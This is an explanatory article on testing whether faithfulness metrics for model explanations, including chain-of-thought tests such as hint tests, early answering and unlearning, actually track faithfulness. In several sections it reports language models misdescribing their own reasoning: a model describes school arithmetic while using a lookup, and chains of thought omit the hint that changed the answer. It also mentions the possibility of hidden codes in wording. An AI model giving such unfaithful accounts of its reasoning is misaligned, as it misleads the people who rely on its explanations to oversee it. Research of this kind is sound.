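# How to check that a faithfulness metric tracks faithfulness

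## What faithfulness metrics measure and why they need checking

A faithfulness metric scores an explanation of a model's output by how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did to reach that output. Such metrics began in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a given result, and are now also applied to the prose explanations that language models write of their own outputs. They matter wherever someone acts on an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error, and a US lender, which by law must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.

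A faithfulness metric can give wrong results. Meta-evaluation means testing the metric itself, rather than using it to test explanations. This is hard because researchers almost never see the process that the metric should track.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction on which much later work leans. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Correctness is a separate matter again: whether the answer is right. (For a statement of confidence, the thing to match is a state in the model, since there is no stretch of reasoning to describe.)

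The sum 36 + 59 shows how correctness, plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, on problems like this one, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. The model combined features that act as a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", with features that calculate. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer, 95, is correct, and the explanation is plausible and arithmetically valid. But the explanation is unfaithful, because it leaves out the lookup and substitutes a method taught in school. If a model instead got the sum wrong and accurately reported the steps it had used, its explanation would be faithful even though its answer was wrong.

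Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further, into four criteria: each step should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They call the four jointly necessary, but also grant that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model may itself reason badly. Soundness can't be necessary, at least on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because a faithful report of bad reasoning contains that bad reasoning.

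### Three kinds of report

Faithfulness metrics were first used to evaluate feature attributions, which assign an importance value to each part of the input, such as each word of a film review. A rationale is a simpler version that only picks out the words that mattered.

The second kind consists of chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and explanations that it gives afterwards. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines the faithfulness of these explanations through the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. Unlike an attribution, a chain of thought can affect the answer as well as explain it, because the model reads its earlier words as it writes later ones. A model could rely heavily on a chain of thought that misdescribes what it is doing, or ignore one that happens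 to describe it well.

The third thing these metrics measure is expressed confidence, the certainty that a model states as a number or in words. A model that always says it is "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated overall, but its statements don't reveal how uncertain it is about a particular question. Metrics for expressed confidence therefore compare the model's statements with some internal signal of uncertainty.

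### Metrics for feature attributions

The two most familiar formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence. Write x for the input, r for the rationale, and m for the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

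Suppose a classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a 0.90 probability of being a negative review, and the explanation picks out "tedious". If the probability falls to 0.30 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and the word evidently mattered. If "tedious" on its own yields 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score is better. When an explanation gives each word a graded score, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in probability.

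Both formulas assume that deleting words from a text shows what the model would do without the information they carry. But "A sometimes film" is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and some of the drop may come from its oddness. Redundancy can also distort the scores. If a review contains two equally damning words, a rationale that names only one of them can score very well on sufficiency and close to zero on comprehensiveness, because the other word keeps the prediction in place. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

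Infidelity is the metric of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It treats the attribution φ as a forecast. If the experimenter changes the input x by an amount I, the importance values, weighted by the change, should add up to the change in the model's output f:

infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

A lower score is better. Choosing I requires an assumption about which changes to the input are meaningful, because the formula doesn't specify them.

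### Metrics for chains of thought

Most tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness involve damaging something and measuring the effect on the answer. They differ in what they assume the damage would do to a model that really used its chain of thought.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Counts as faithful when | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain off partway and asks for the answer | The answer changes | If the answer survives deletion of the text, the model did not use the text |
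| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes | A model that relies on a step will follow an error in it |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the whole chain with dots | The answer changes | If dots do as well as words, the words did no work |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain | The answer stays | Rewording keeps the meaning and destroys any code in the phrasing |
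| Hint test | Adds a suggested answer to the prompt | The chain mentions the hint | An influence that flips the answer belongs in the explanation |
| Unlearning of steps | Erases one step's content from the model's weights | The answer changes for at least one step | The erasure removes that content and little else |

The first four come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Early answering and adding mistakes are tests for post-hoc reasoning, text that the model produces once the conclusion is already certain. Filler tokens address the worry that the extra length merely buys the model more computation, which it then does silently. Paraphrasing addresses hidden messages in word choice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*,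 score the three tests in which the answer should change by one graded formula:

effect = p(a | x, c) − p(a | x, c′)

Here x is the question, c the original chain, c′ the damaged chain, and a the model's first answer. The step-removal score is similar, but averages such effects over the deletion of single steps. Lanham and colleagues themselves counted how often the answer stayed the same at each cut and took the area over that curve, so 0 means the answer never changed. On a 175-billion-parameter model, early answering gave 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

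The model plainly doesn't need a chain of thought on ARC Easy, because it gets 96% of the questions right with or without one. The 0.02 score indicates unfaithfulness only under the assumption in the table, that reasoning the model doesn't need is unfaithful. One of the study's main results, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks, relies on the same assumption. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. That is solid evidence that the larger model depends less on its text, but it doesn't show that the text describes the model's reasoning less well. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it.

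The hint test asks for a disclosure. Take a question that the model answers with ŷ, add a hint h such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B differs from ŷ, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to B. Then:

score = 1 if the new chain mentions h, and 0 if it does not

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains failed for every dataset and type of hint. They argued that the test is too harsh, because a written explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so an omission may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. Two results support their argument. Replacing the failed chains with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so those chains were influencing the answer. For one model,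 the chance that at least one chain would mention the professor's hint also rose to nearly 0.9 when they drew sixteen samples.

The second result is weaker than the first. It shows that the model can mention the hint, which is only weak evidence about whether the original chain of thought, which left the hint out, was a fair account. Extra samples barely helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was given as black squares beside an option. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but still regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. The main question seems to be whether an explanation may leave out the one thing that changed the answer. That omission is surely unacceptable to someone checking for improper influence, but it may be acceptable to someone who wants to know whether the written steps affected the answer.

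Unlearning answers a different complaint. Deleting a sentence from the page does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may simply reconstruct the missing step. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore intervene on the weights. They split the chain into steps, train the model briefly to make one step less likely, and then ask for the answer with no chain at all. With y as the original answer, M as the original model and Mᵢ as the model after unlearning step i:

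hard score = 1 if the answer changes for any i, and 0 if it never does

soft score for step i = p(y | M) − p(y | Mᵢ)

The unlearning test is valid only if it removes the target reasoning step without damaging the rest of the model, so it includes three controls. The step must become less probable, answers to twenty other questions from the same dataset should stay the same, and scores on a general knowledge test should hold. Even with these controls, the hard score, which is based on whether answers change, is treated as a lower bound on faithfulness. If no answer changes, the chain may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed to remove the step, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer.

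### The assumptions underneath

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the evaluation methods of their day and found three assumptions beneath them. They set these out without vouching for them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Under this assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. The assumption is strictly false, because a lookup table and an adding machine can give the same answer to every sum. The prediction assumption is that similar decisions on similar inputs imply similar reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is very weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since even random reasoning would keep the label half the time on a task with two classes. When an attribution changes after a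 tiny edit to the text, the method may be unstable, or it may be correctly reflecting a change in the model's reasoning.

The last assumption, linearity, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness depend on this assumption, which does not hold for the review with two damning words.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so the two will always disagree on some inputs. Finding one such input shows that a method isn't perfectly faithful, but that tells a user almost nothing. They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of inputs. This is sensible, but it requires more of the metric, which has to rank explanations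 correctly rather than find a single good counterexample.

### No answer key

Researchers ordinarily check a measuring instrument against known cases. They lack known cases for faithfulness metrics because they cannot observe the model's true process, which is also why they propose the metrics. Lanham and colleagues describe this as a key limitation of their work. Without a separate view of the model's internal reasoning, they cannot know whether a chain of thought is faithful to it, or how much weight to give each of their tests relative to the others.

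Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a way to check faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need the explanation, so they grade plausibility instead. An experiment by Ju and colleagues shows how wrong such grades could be. They trained a reading-comprehension model on passages with multiple-choice questions, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original prediction on 64% of the items. A person marking the evidence would surely mark the question, but for many of these items a faithful explanation would not.

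That leaves comparing the metric with another metric, which Ju and colleagues show is circular. Deleting the words that an attribution ranks highest and measuring the drop is itself a way of attributing importance. When only one word is deleted, it is leave-one-out, one of the oldest attribution methods. So a deletion metric measures how closely one attribution method resembles another. Ju and colleagues tested leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on a sentiment classifier, and found that which method came first depended on how the metric altered the text. When the metric deleted the top-ranked words, leave-one-out scored highest, with 0.541 against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When it replaced those words with substitutes from the language model BERT, Marg, which also works by considering such substitutes, came first. HEDGE was last on both metrics but came first on a third they built, which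 masks the unimportant words, close to how HEDGE itself works.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal for infidelity under some choice of perturbation. They saw this as a strength, because it makes infidelity a unifying framework. But it also means that the choice of perturbation can decide which attribution scores better, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features are both present, f = x₁ × x₂, with both equal to 1. Attribution A gives each feature an importance of 1, and attribution B gives each ½. Removing one feature lowers the output by 1. A predicts a drop of 1, so its infidelity (the squared error) is 0, while B predicts ½, for an infidelity of ¼. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, but now A predicts 2, for an infidelity of 1, and B predicts 1, for an infidelity of 0.

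Metrics based on a model's internal activity need checking too. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find those active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They delete the shared features and take the drop in the answer's probability as a measure of the chain's faithfulness. Simple overlap between the two sets of features predicted this drop poorly, as high overlap made a large drop only 8% more likely than the base rate. That counts against overlap only if the drop is the better measure of faithfulness. Their controls are careful, and deleting the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But they used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and they compared the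 runs at the point of answering. The shared features might therefore largely encode the answer itself, in which case deleting them would lower the answer's probability however badly the chain described how the model reached it.

The same caution applies to Zaman and Srivastava's use of filler tokens and unlearning against the hint test. When metrics conflict, at least one is wrong or they measure different things, and we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

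### Reliability, validity and AUROC

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, which helps clarify what a check can establish about a metric. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures the property it is named after. For example, the number of words in a chain of thought is a perfectly reliable metric but not a valid measure of faithfulness.

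In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) formalize the problem of missing ground truth as the Challenge of Unverifiability. A metric takes an explanation as its input, and because nobody can verify the explanation, nobody can verify the metric's output either. They conclude that a metric's validity cannot be established without ground truth, but its reliability can still be studied by varying what is observable, such as the input and the model's weights, and seeing how the score changes. This conclusion holds for ordinary trained models, but there can be exceptions when the experimenter knows in advance what the model's output is based on.

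When we know which explanations are faithful, the usual summary of a metric's success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the metric scores a random faithful explanation above a random unfaithful one. Suppose a metric gives two faithful explanations 0.9 and 0.4, and three unfaithful ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one. The 0.9 is higher than all three unfaithful scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the metric orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5. If the metric had ranked the five explanations in reverse, it would have ordered only one pair correctly, for an AUROC of 0.17, which would mean that its scores carry information but tend to be higher for unfaithful explanations.

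A metric can rank cases in the reverse of the expected order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports an AUROC well below 0.5 for the step-removal score. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one of the newly proposed metrics clearly separated two models, but in the opposite order to the one predicted. AUROC measures only order, so a metric with a high AUROC may still have no sensible threshold for calling an explanation faithful. Some papers also treat the unfaithful case as the positive one, so the reader has to check which way round the labels go.

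An AUROC is only as reliable as its labels, and the available checks differ mainly in how they get labels or do without them. Reliability tests repeat the measurement or compare several metrics, and need no labels. Controlled perturbation tests change an explanation in a way that should make it worse, then check whether the score falls. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced diagnosticity, the share of such pairs that a metric orders correctly. Planted ground truth tests use a model or task built so that the real basis of the output is known beforehand. Other checks compare the metric with an outside standard, either human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against, or tests of whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour. Attacks on the score try to raise it without making the explanation more faithful. Training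 a model on the score also pushes it up, but automatically, and other metrics can then show whether anything else improved.

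## Reliability and agreement between metrics

The easiest way to check a faithfulness metric is to test whether its scores stay stable when nothing relevant changes, and whether it ranks explanations in roughly the same order as other faithfulness metrics. These tests need no labels and assume only that faithfulness metrics should meet both conditions. A metric can pass both tests and still be invalid, but a failure needs to be explained.

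### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists can't observe traits such as intelligence directly either, and they have long judged their tests by consistency. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) applied the psychologists' statistics to metrics for saliency maps, which are feature attributions that give each pixel of an image an importance value. In the paper's analogy, the neural network takes the tests, each saliency method is a test, the metric's values are the scores, and each image is a different examiner who gives all the tests.

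They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made maps of its 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. They added edge detection, a filter that outlines shapes and makes no use of the network at all. One of their metrics was AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, which replaces pixels one after another and averages the fall in the network's confidence f:

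AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(xₖ) ], summed over k = 1 to L

Here xₖ is the image after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements. A faithful map should produce a large fall in confidence when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and a small fall when the least relevant are. The other metric replaces single pixels and correlates the falls in confidence with the pixels' importance values. Its original name is "faithfulness", but "pixel correlation" is less confusing.

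| Kind of reliability | What should stay the same | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | The ranking of saliency methods from image to image | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Which images score well, whichever saliency method made the map | Average Spearman correlation between methods | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Scores from one metric to another | Spearman correlation between metrics | 0.00 to 0.34 for pixel correlation against AOPC, most relevant first |

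Spearman correlation compares two rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement among the images' rankings, Dₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

α is 1 when every image yields the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are random, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result, 0.48, means that the images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Including edge detection raised this figure, because AOPC ranked it low fairly consistently when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. Without edge detection, α fell to 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when the pixels were replaced with random colours instead of the average colour.

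How much this inconsistency counts against the metrics depends on how they are used. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, reuse the test because they want to choose a saliency method for future images, and a ranking that changes with every image doesn't help much with that choice. But one method may be more faithful on images of frogs and another on images of ships, and an accurate metric would then rank them differently depending on the image. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the network, the saliency method and the metric are so entangled that it is very hard to say which of them causes the inconsistency.

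Their comparison of the two deletion orders is more damaging. AOPC with the most relevant pixels deleted first correlated positively with AOPC with the least relevant deleted first, at between 0.11 and 0.77. Lower scores are better when the least relevant pixels go first, so maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. Perhaps the network loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are deleted.

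The ranking of saliency methods also changed with the order of removal. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores, and gradient × input, which had been at or near the top in the other order, came last. Edge detection can't be a faithful account of a network it never uses, so this is one of the rare cases in which we know that an explanation is unfaithful, and the metric put it near the top. Edge detection scores well because it gives low importance to large patches of flat colour, and painting over those removes little that the network needs.

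All of this comes from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues offer it as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. (MetaQuantus, the toolkit from Hedström and colleagues, extends the idea by altering inputs and models on purpose.)

### Rankings on tabular data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) considered a user with a classifier, tabular data and too many explanations to choose from. They combined three attribution methods with four baselines, the reference points against which a method measures a feature's contribution. They also included random explanations, and ranked all the explanations with three metrics on five datasets.

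PGI, the prediction gap on important features, perturbs the k top-ranked features and averages the change in the prediction. Ablation perturbs features in order of importance and tracks how much worse the classifier gets. Bottleneck distance summarizes the geometric shape of each set of explanations, without any perturbation, and gives the best score to the set closest to the others on average.

Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus on faithfulness. But their results show more agreement at the top of the rankings, where PGI and ablation give the same top three in the same order on all five datasets. Most of the disagreement about the top candidates comes from bottleneck distance. This seems little cause for concern because, as they point out, the distance only measures similarity, so it will probably select a poor candidate if most of them are poor.

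PGI also has problems. In a test on a simple linear model, where the correct explanations are known, a growing share of the explanations was shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong cases. The ablation score got steadily worse, as it should, but PGI's score did not. On a dataset of spam emails, PGI ranked one baseline first for k up to 11, another for k up to 41, and a third above that, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing k. With one kind of noise, PGI ranked random explanations above those from one of the real baselines.

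### Tests of what language models say about themselves

Psychologists sometimes check a test by giving it twice. Tomsett and colleagues skipped this check because their network and saliency methods always return the same output. Language models usually vary their output from run to run. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran a set of existing tests three times on the same 100 questions with seven models. The results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time.

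In the main comparison of 11 models on five tasks, the tests also gave very different results. On e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA 2-7B was faithful in 1% of cases according to a hint test and 65% according to a counterfactual edit test. The counterfactual edit test inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions any insertion that changed the answer.

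Results from GPT-2, a much weaker model, partly explain this disagreement. It scored 0% on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes, and 100% on paraphrasing and the hint test. GPT-2 gave the same answer whatever happened to the text, and an unchanged answer fails the first three tests but passes the other two. This version of the hint test passes a model that ignores the hint. Stronger models show traces of the same pattern. For eight of the 11 models on e-SNLI, the early-answering and paraphrasing scores add up to between 96 and 105, though the fit is looser on some of the other tasks. Both tests seem to measure how easily a model changes its answer, but they score it in opposite directions.

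Parcalabescu and Frank conclude more broadly that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests measure self-consistency, since they edit the model's input and check whether its outputs are still consistent with each other. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, stay consistent, and pass. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and add that a model may pass only because nobody has found the edit that would make it fail.

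A pass does show only self-consistency, but that term understates what some of the tests can show. Cutting a chain of thought short is an experiment on the model, and if the answer changes, then it depends on the text, even if the text misdescribes the reasoning.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, goes a little further inside. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns:

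CC-SHAP = 1 − distance( C(answer), C(explanation) )

C is the list of contributions, and the distance is small when the two lists have similar proportions. Repeated runs gave nearly the same CC-SHAP values even when the explanations differed. Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness. It seems debatable to me even as a necessary condition, since a model may justify its answer using words in the question that it didn't use to choose the answer.

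### Three classifiers, one set of chains

Hint tests can also disagree because a person or a program has to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 chains. The chains came from 12 models with downloadable weights, and in every case the model had switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested.

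The simplest classifier searched for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", and counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful. A pipeline that passed the remaining chains to a panel of three language models counted 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet was only 2.9 percentage points for one type of hint, but 43.4 points for sycophancy hints, in which someone suggests an answer. For those, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the chains. That sounds better than it is, because the pipeline passed 97.3% of them and Sonnet 53.9%, and random verdicts at those rates would agree 53.7% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

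κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The disagreements were also almost all in the same direction. The pipeline passed 883 sycophancy chains that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet passed two that the pipeline did not.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so it's hard to say how stable rankings are in general.

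Young attributes the gap to two ideas of what makes a chain faithful. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The wording patterns pass the chain because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet fails it because it presents the hint as incidental and the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young calls both readings defensible. I think Sonnet's verdict is closer to faithfulness in this case, because the model gave a different answer before the hint appeared and so probably didn't reach B independently. A mention may still be enough for a human monitor, whose needs are different from what faithfulness requires.

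Some of the gap may also be error. Sonnet passed a chain that mentioned only the "expected format", which it took as a reference to a hint in the question's metadata. This looks more like a generous guess than a stricter standard. Young had no human labels to separate mistakes from differences of definition.

### Disagreement without any error

Two metrics can disagree even when both are free of noise and work as designed. For example, a model might score 0.9 on a text of three words, A, B and C, and also on AC and BC. It might score 0.8 on A, B and AB, and 0.5 on C alone. A and B are then interchangeable, and C adds a little to either.

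| Rationale | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency ranks {A} above {C} as a one-word rationale because A alone nearly restores the model's score. Comprehensiveness ranks {C} above {A} because B can replace A, but no other word can replace C. The metrics also disagree on two-word rationales. Sufficiency ranks {A, C} above {A, B}, and comprehensiveness does the reverse. If the experimenter deletes one word at a time, infidelity gives a perfect score to an attribution of 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, even though deleting A and B together lowers the model's score by 0.4.

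Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations that they put in strictly opposite orders. One such case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often the metrics disagree. To explain the disagreements, they break each metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparison), what to count as a good response from the model (the assessment), and how to combine the results (the aggregation).

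| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How high the score stays | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | How far the score falls | None needed |
| AOPC | Inputs that lose more and more top-ranked features | How far the score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs changed in ways the experimenter selects | Squared error of the attribution's forecast | Average |
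| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The actual fall, paired with the sum of the importance values | Correlation |

On this account, a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim. The claim might be that a rationale's words are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction needs them. In the three-word text, the first claim is nearly true of {A} and the second is false. We therefore can't say which metric is right without specifying what the explanation claims.

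In one example, a lender must give a rejected applicant two reasons. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which divide joint effects among the factors involved, gives credit history and credit use 2 points each, so the notice names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of those two omitted factors would remove all 4 points. If credit use was recorded incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

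Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one makes no difference, so both would be ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule and ask the evaluator to justify the choice by the purpose of the notice, which includes helping applicants find errors.

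I find this convincing for attributions and rationales, which are all they claim to cover, but it supports less about faithfulness in general than it might seem to. Their scheme admits only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so all the metrics share that standard. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation disagrees with the standard itself, and choosing better comparisons won't resolve that.

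### Error, or different questions?

Two metrics can disagree because of noise or because they measure different things, and their reliabilities can help to tell which. Noise limits how well the metrics can agree: if their reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(r₁ × r₂). *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which develops sets of standing instructions for a language model's creative work, checked its metrics for novelty and diversity. Each metric ranked the methods almost identically on two halves of the prompts, with a reliability of at least 0.98, but different metrics agreed only moderately, so noise can't explain their disagreement.

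*DocXEval* (2026) evaluates explanations of models that read documents. One attribution metric correlated with several others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two correlated with none of the rest. Those two also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably, so their lack of correlation seems more likely to be due to noise than to their measuring something else of interest.

How to interpret disagreement also depends on whether the metrics were meant to measure different things. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were, so a conflict between them is not evidence against either. But Tomsett and colleagues compared two versions of AOPC that differed only in whether the replacement pixels were average grey or random colours, and the two correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. Hardly anyone who uses AOPC intends to measure the effect of one replacement colour rather than the other. PGI's dependence on k is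 a similar problem, unless the user has a reason to care about exactly eleven features. Pass marks can also create disagreement. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48% of a set of common-sense questions, but one of them passes only the top quarter of its scores, so even identical rankings could produce different verdicts.

Low correlations between metrics don't show that they measure different things, because a metric that returned random numbers would also have low correlations with all the others. Wang and colleagues compared their metric, which deletes features inside the model, with older chain-of-thought metrics on one model and one dataset. The correlations were about 0.10 with metrics that alter the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with another metric based on the model's internals. They call this expected and take it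 as confirmation that their metric captures something complementary. It may, but to show this, a metric's designers need to state what it measures and then test it on cases where the answer is known.

### Why agreement proves little

High correlations between metrics don't establish validity either, because the metrics can share faults. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that its conclusions don't depend on the choice of metric, since three measures of how much an intervention changes a model's answer correlate at 0.67 or more. Two of them, the change in the answer's probability and the change in its logarithm, rank cases almost identically. This is almost inevitable, because both are computed from the same probabilities after the same interventions. The correlations are good evidence that the findings don't depend on the choice of scale, but if the interventions are a poor test of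 faithfulness, all three measures are too.

PGI and ablation both disturb the features that an explanation ranks highest. They could therefore favor the same explanations because those are the most faithful, or because disturbing their top-ranked features produces the strangest inputs. Agreement would be stronger evidence that the metrics track faithfulness if they had little in common, such as one that deletes text and one that erases knowledge from the model's weights. Even those might both give higher scores to a model that changes its answer easily. A shared flaw like this could also explain why training on one metric raises scores on another.

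## Controlled perturbations of explanations and test settings

An experimenter can test a single metric by deliberately changing an explanation or the test setting and comparing the metric's score before and after. The score should stay nearly the same if the change is unrelated to faithfulness, and it should fall if the change makes the explanation less faithful. A metric has to meet both conditions. One that gives every explanation 0.7 meets only the first, and one that returns random numbers fails the first because its score changes even when faithfulness doesn't. It is hard to find a change that surely makes an explanation less faithful when nobody knows how faithful it was to begin with.

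### MetaQuantus

MetaQuantus, a toolkit from Hedström and colleagues, applies this logic to metrics for image classifiers. It disturbs the image or the network's weights, uses the attribution method to explain the disturbed case, and scores the new explanation with the metric. A disturbance counts as minor if the network still predicts the same class, and as disruptive if the prediction changes. For images, minor disturbances use random noise of at most 0.001 per pixel value, and disruptive ones use up to 1.

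They repeat each disturbance several times and compute four numbers between 0 and 1, for which higher is always better:

| | After a minor disturbance | After a disruptive disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency within an explanation method | p-value for a difference between the old and new scores | 1 minus that p-value |
| Consistency between explanation methods | Share of methods that keep their rank | Share of scores that get worse |

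The combined score is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten metrics, two from each of five categories. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best and worst of the ten were both faithfulness metrics. Pixel-flipping, a close relative of AOPC, scored highest at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the importance of random sets of pixels with the effect of replacing them, scored lowest at 0.480.

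The faithfulness metrics averaged 0.59. Randomisation metrics, which check that an explanation changes when the weights or the class change, averaged 0.65, and metrics of robustness to slight noise averaged 0.61. Complexity metrics, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few pixels, averaged 0.60. Localisation metrics, which check that the important pixels lie on the labelled object, averaged 0.56.

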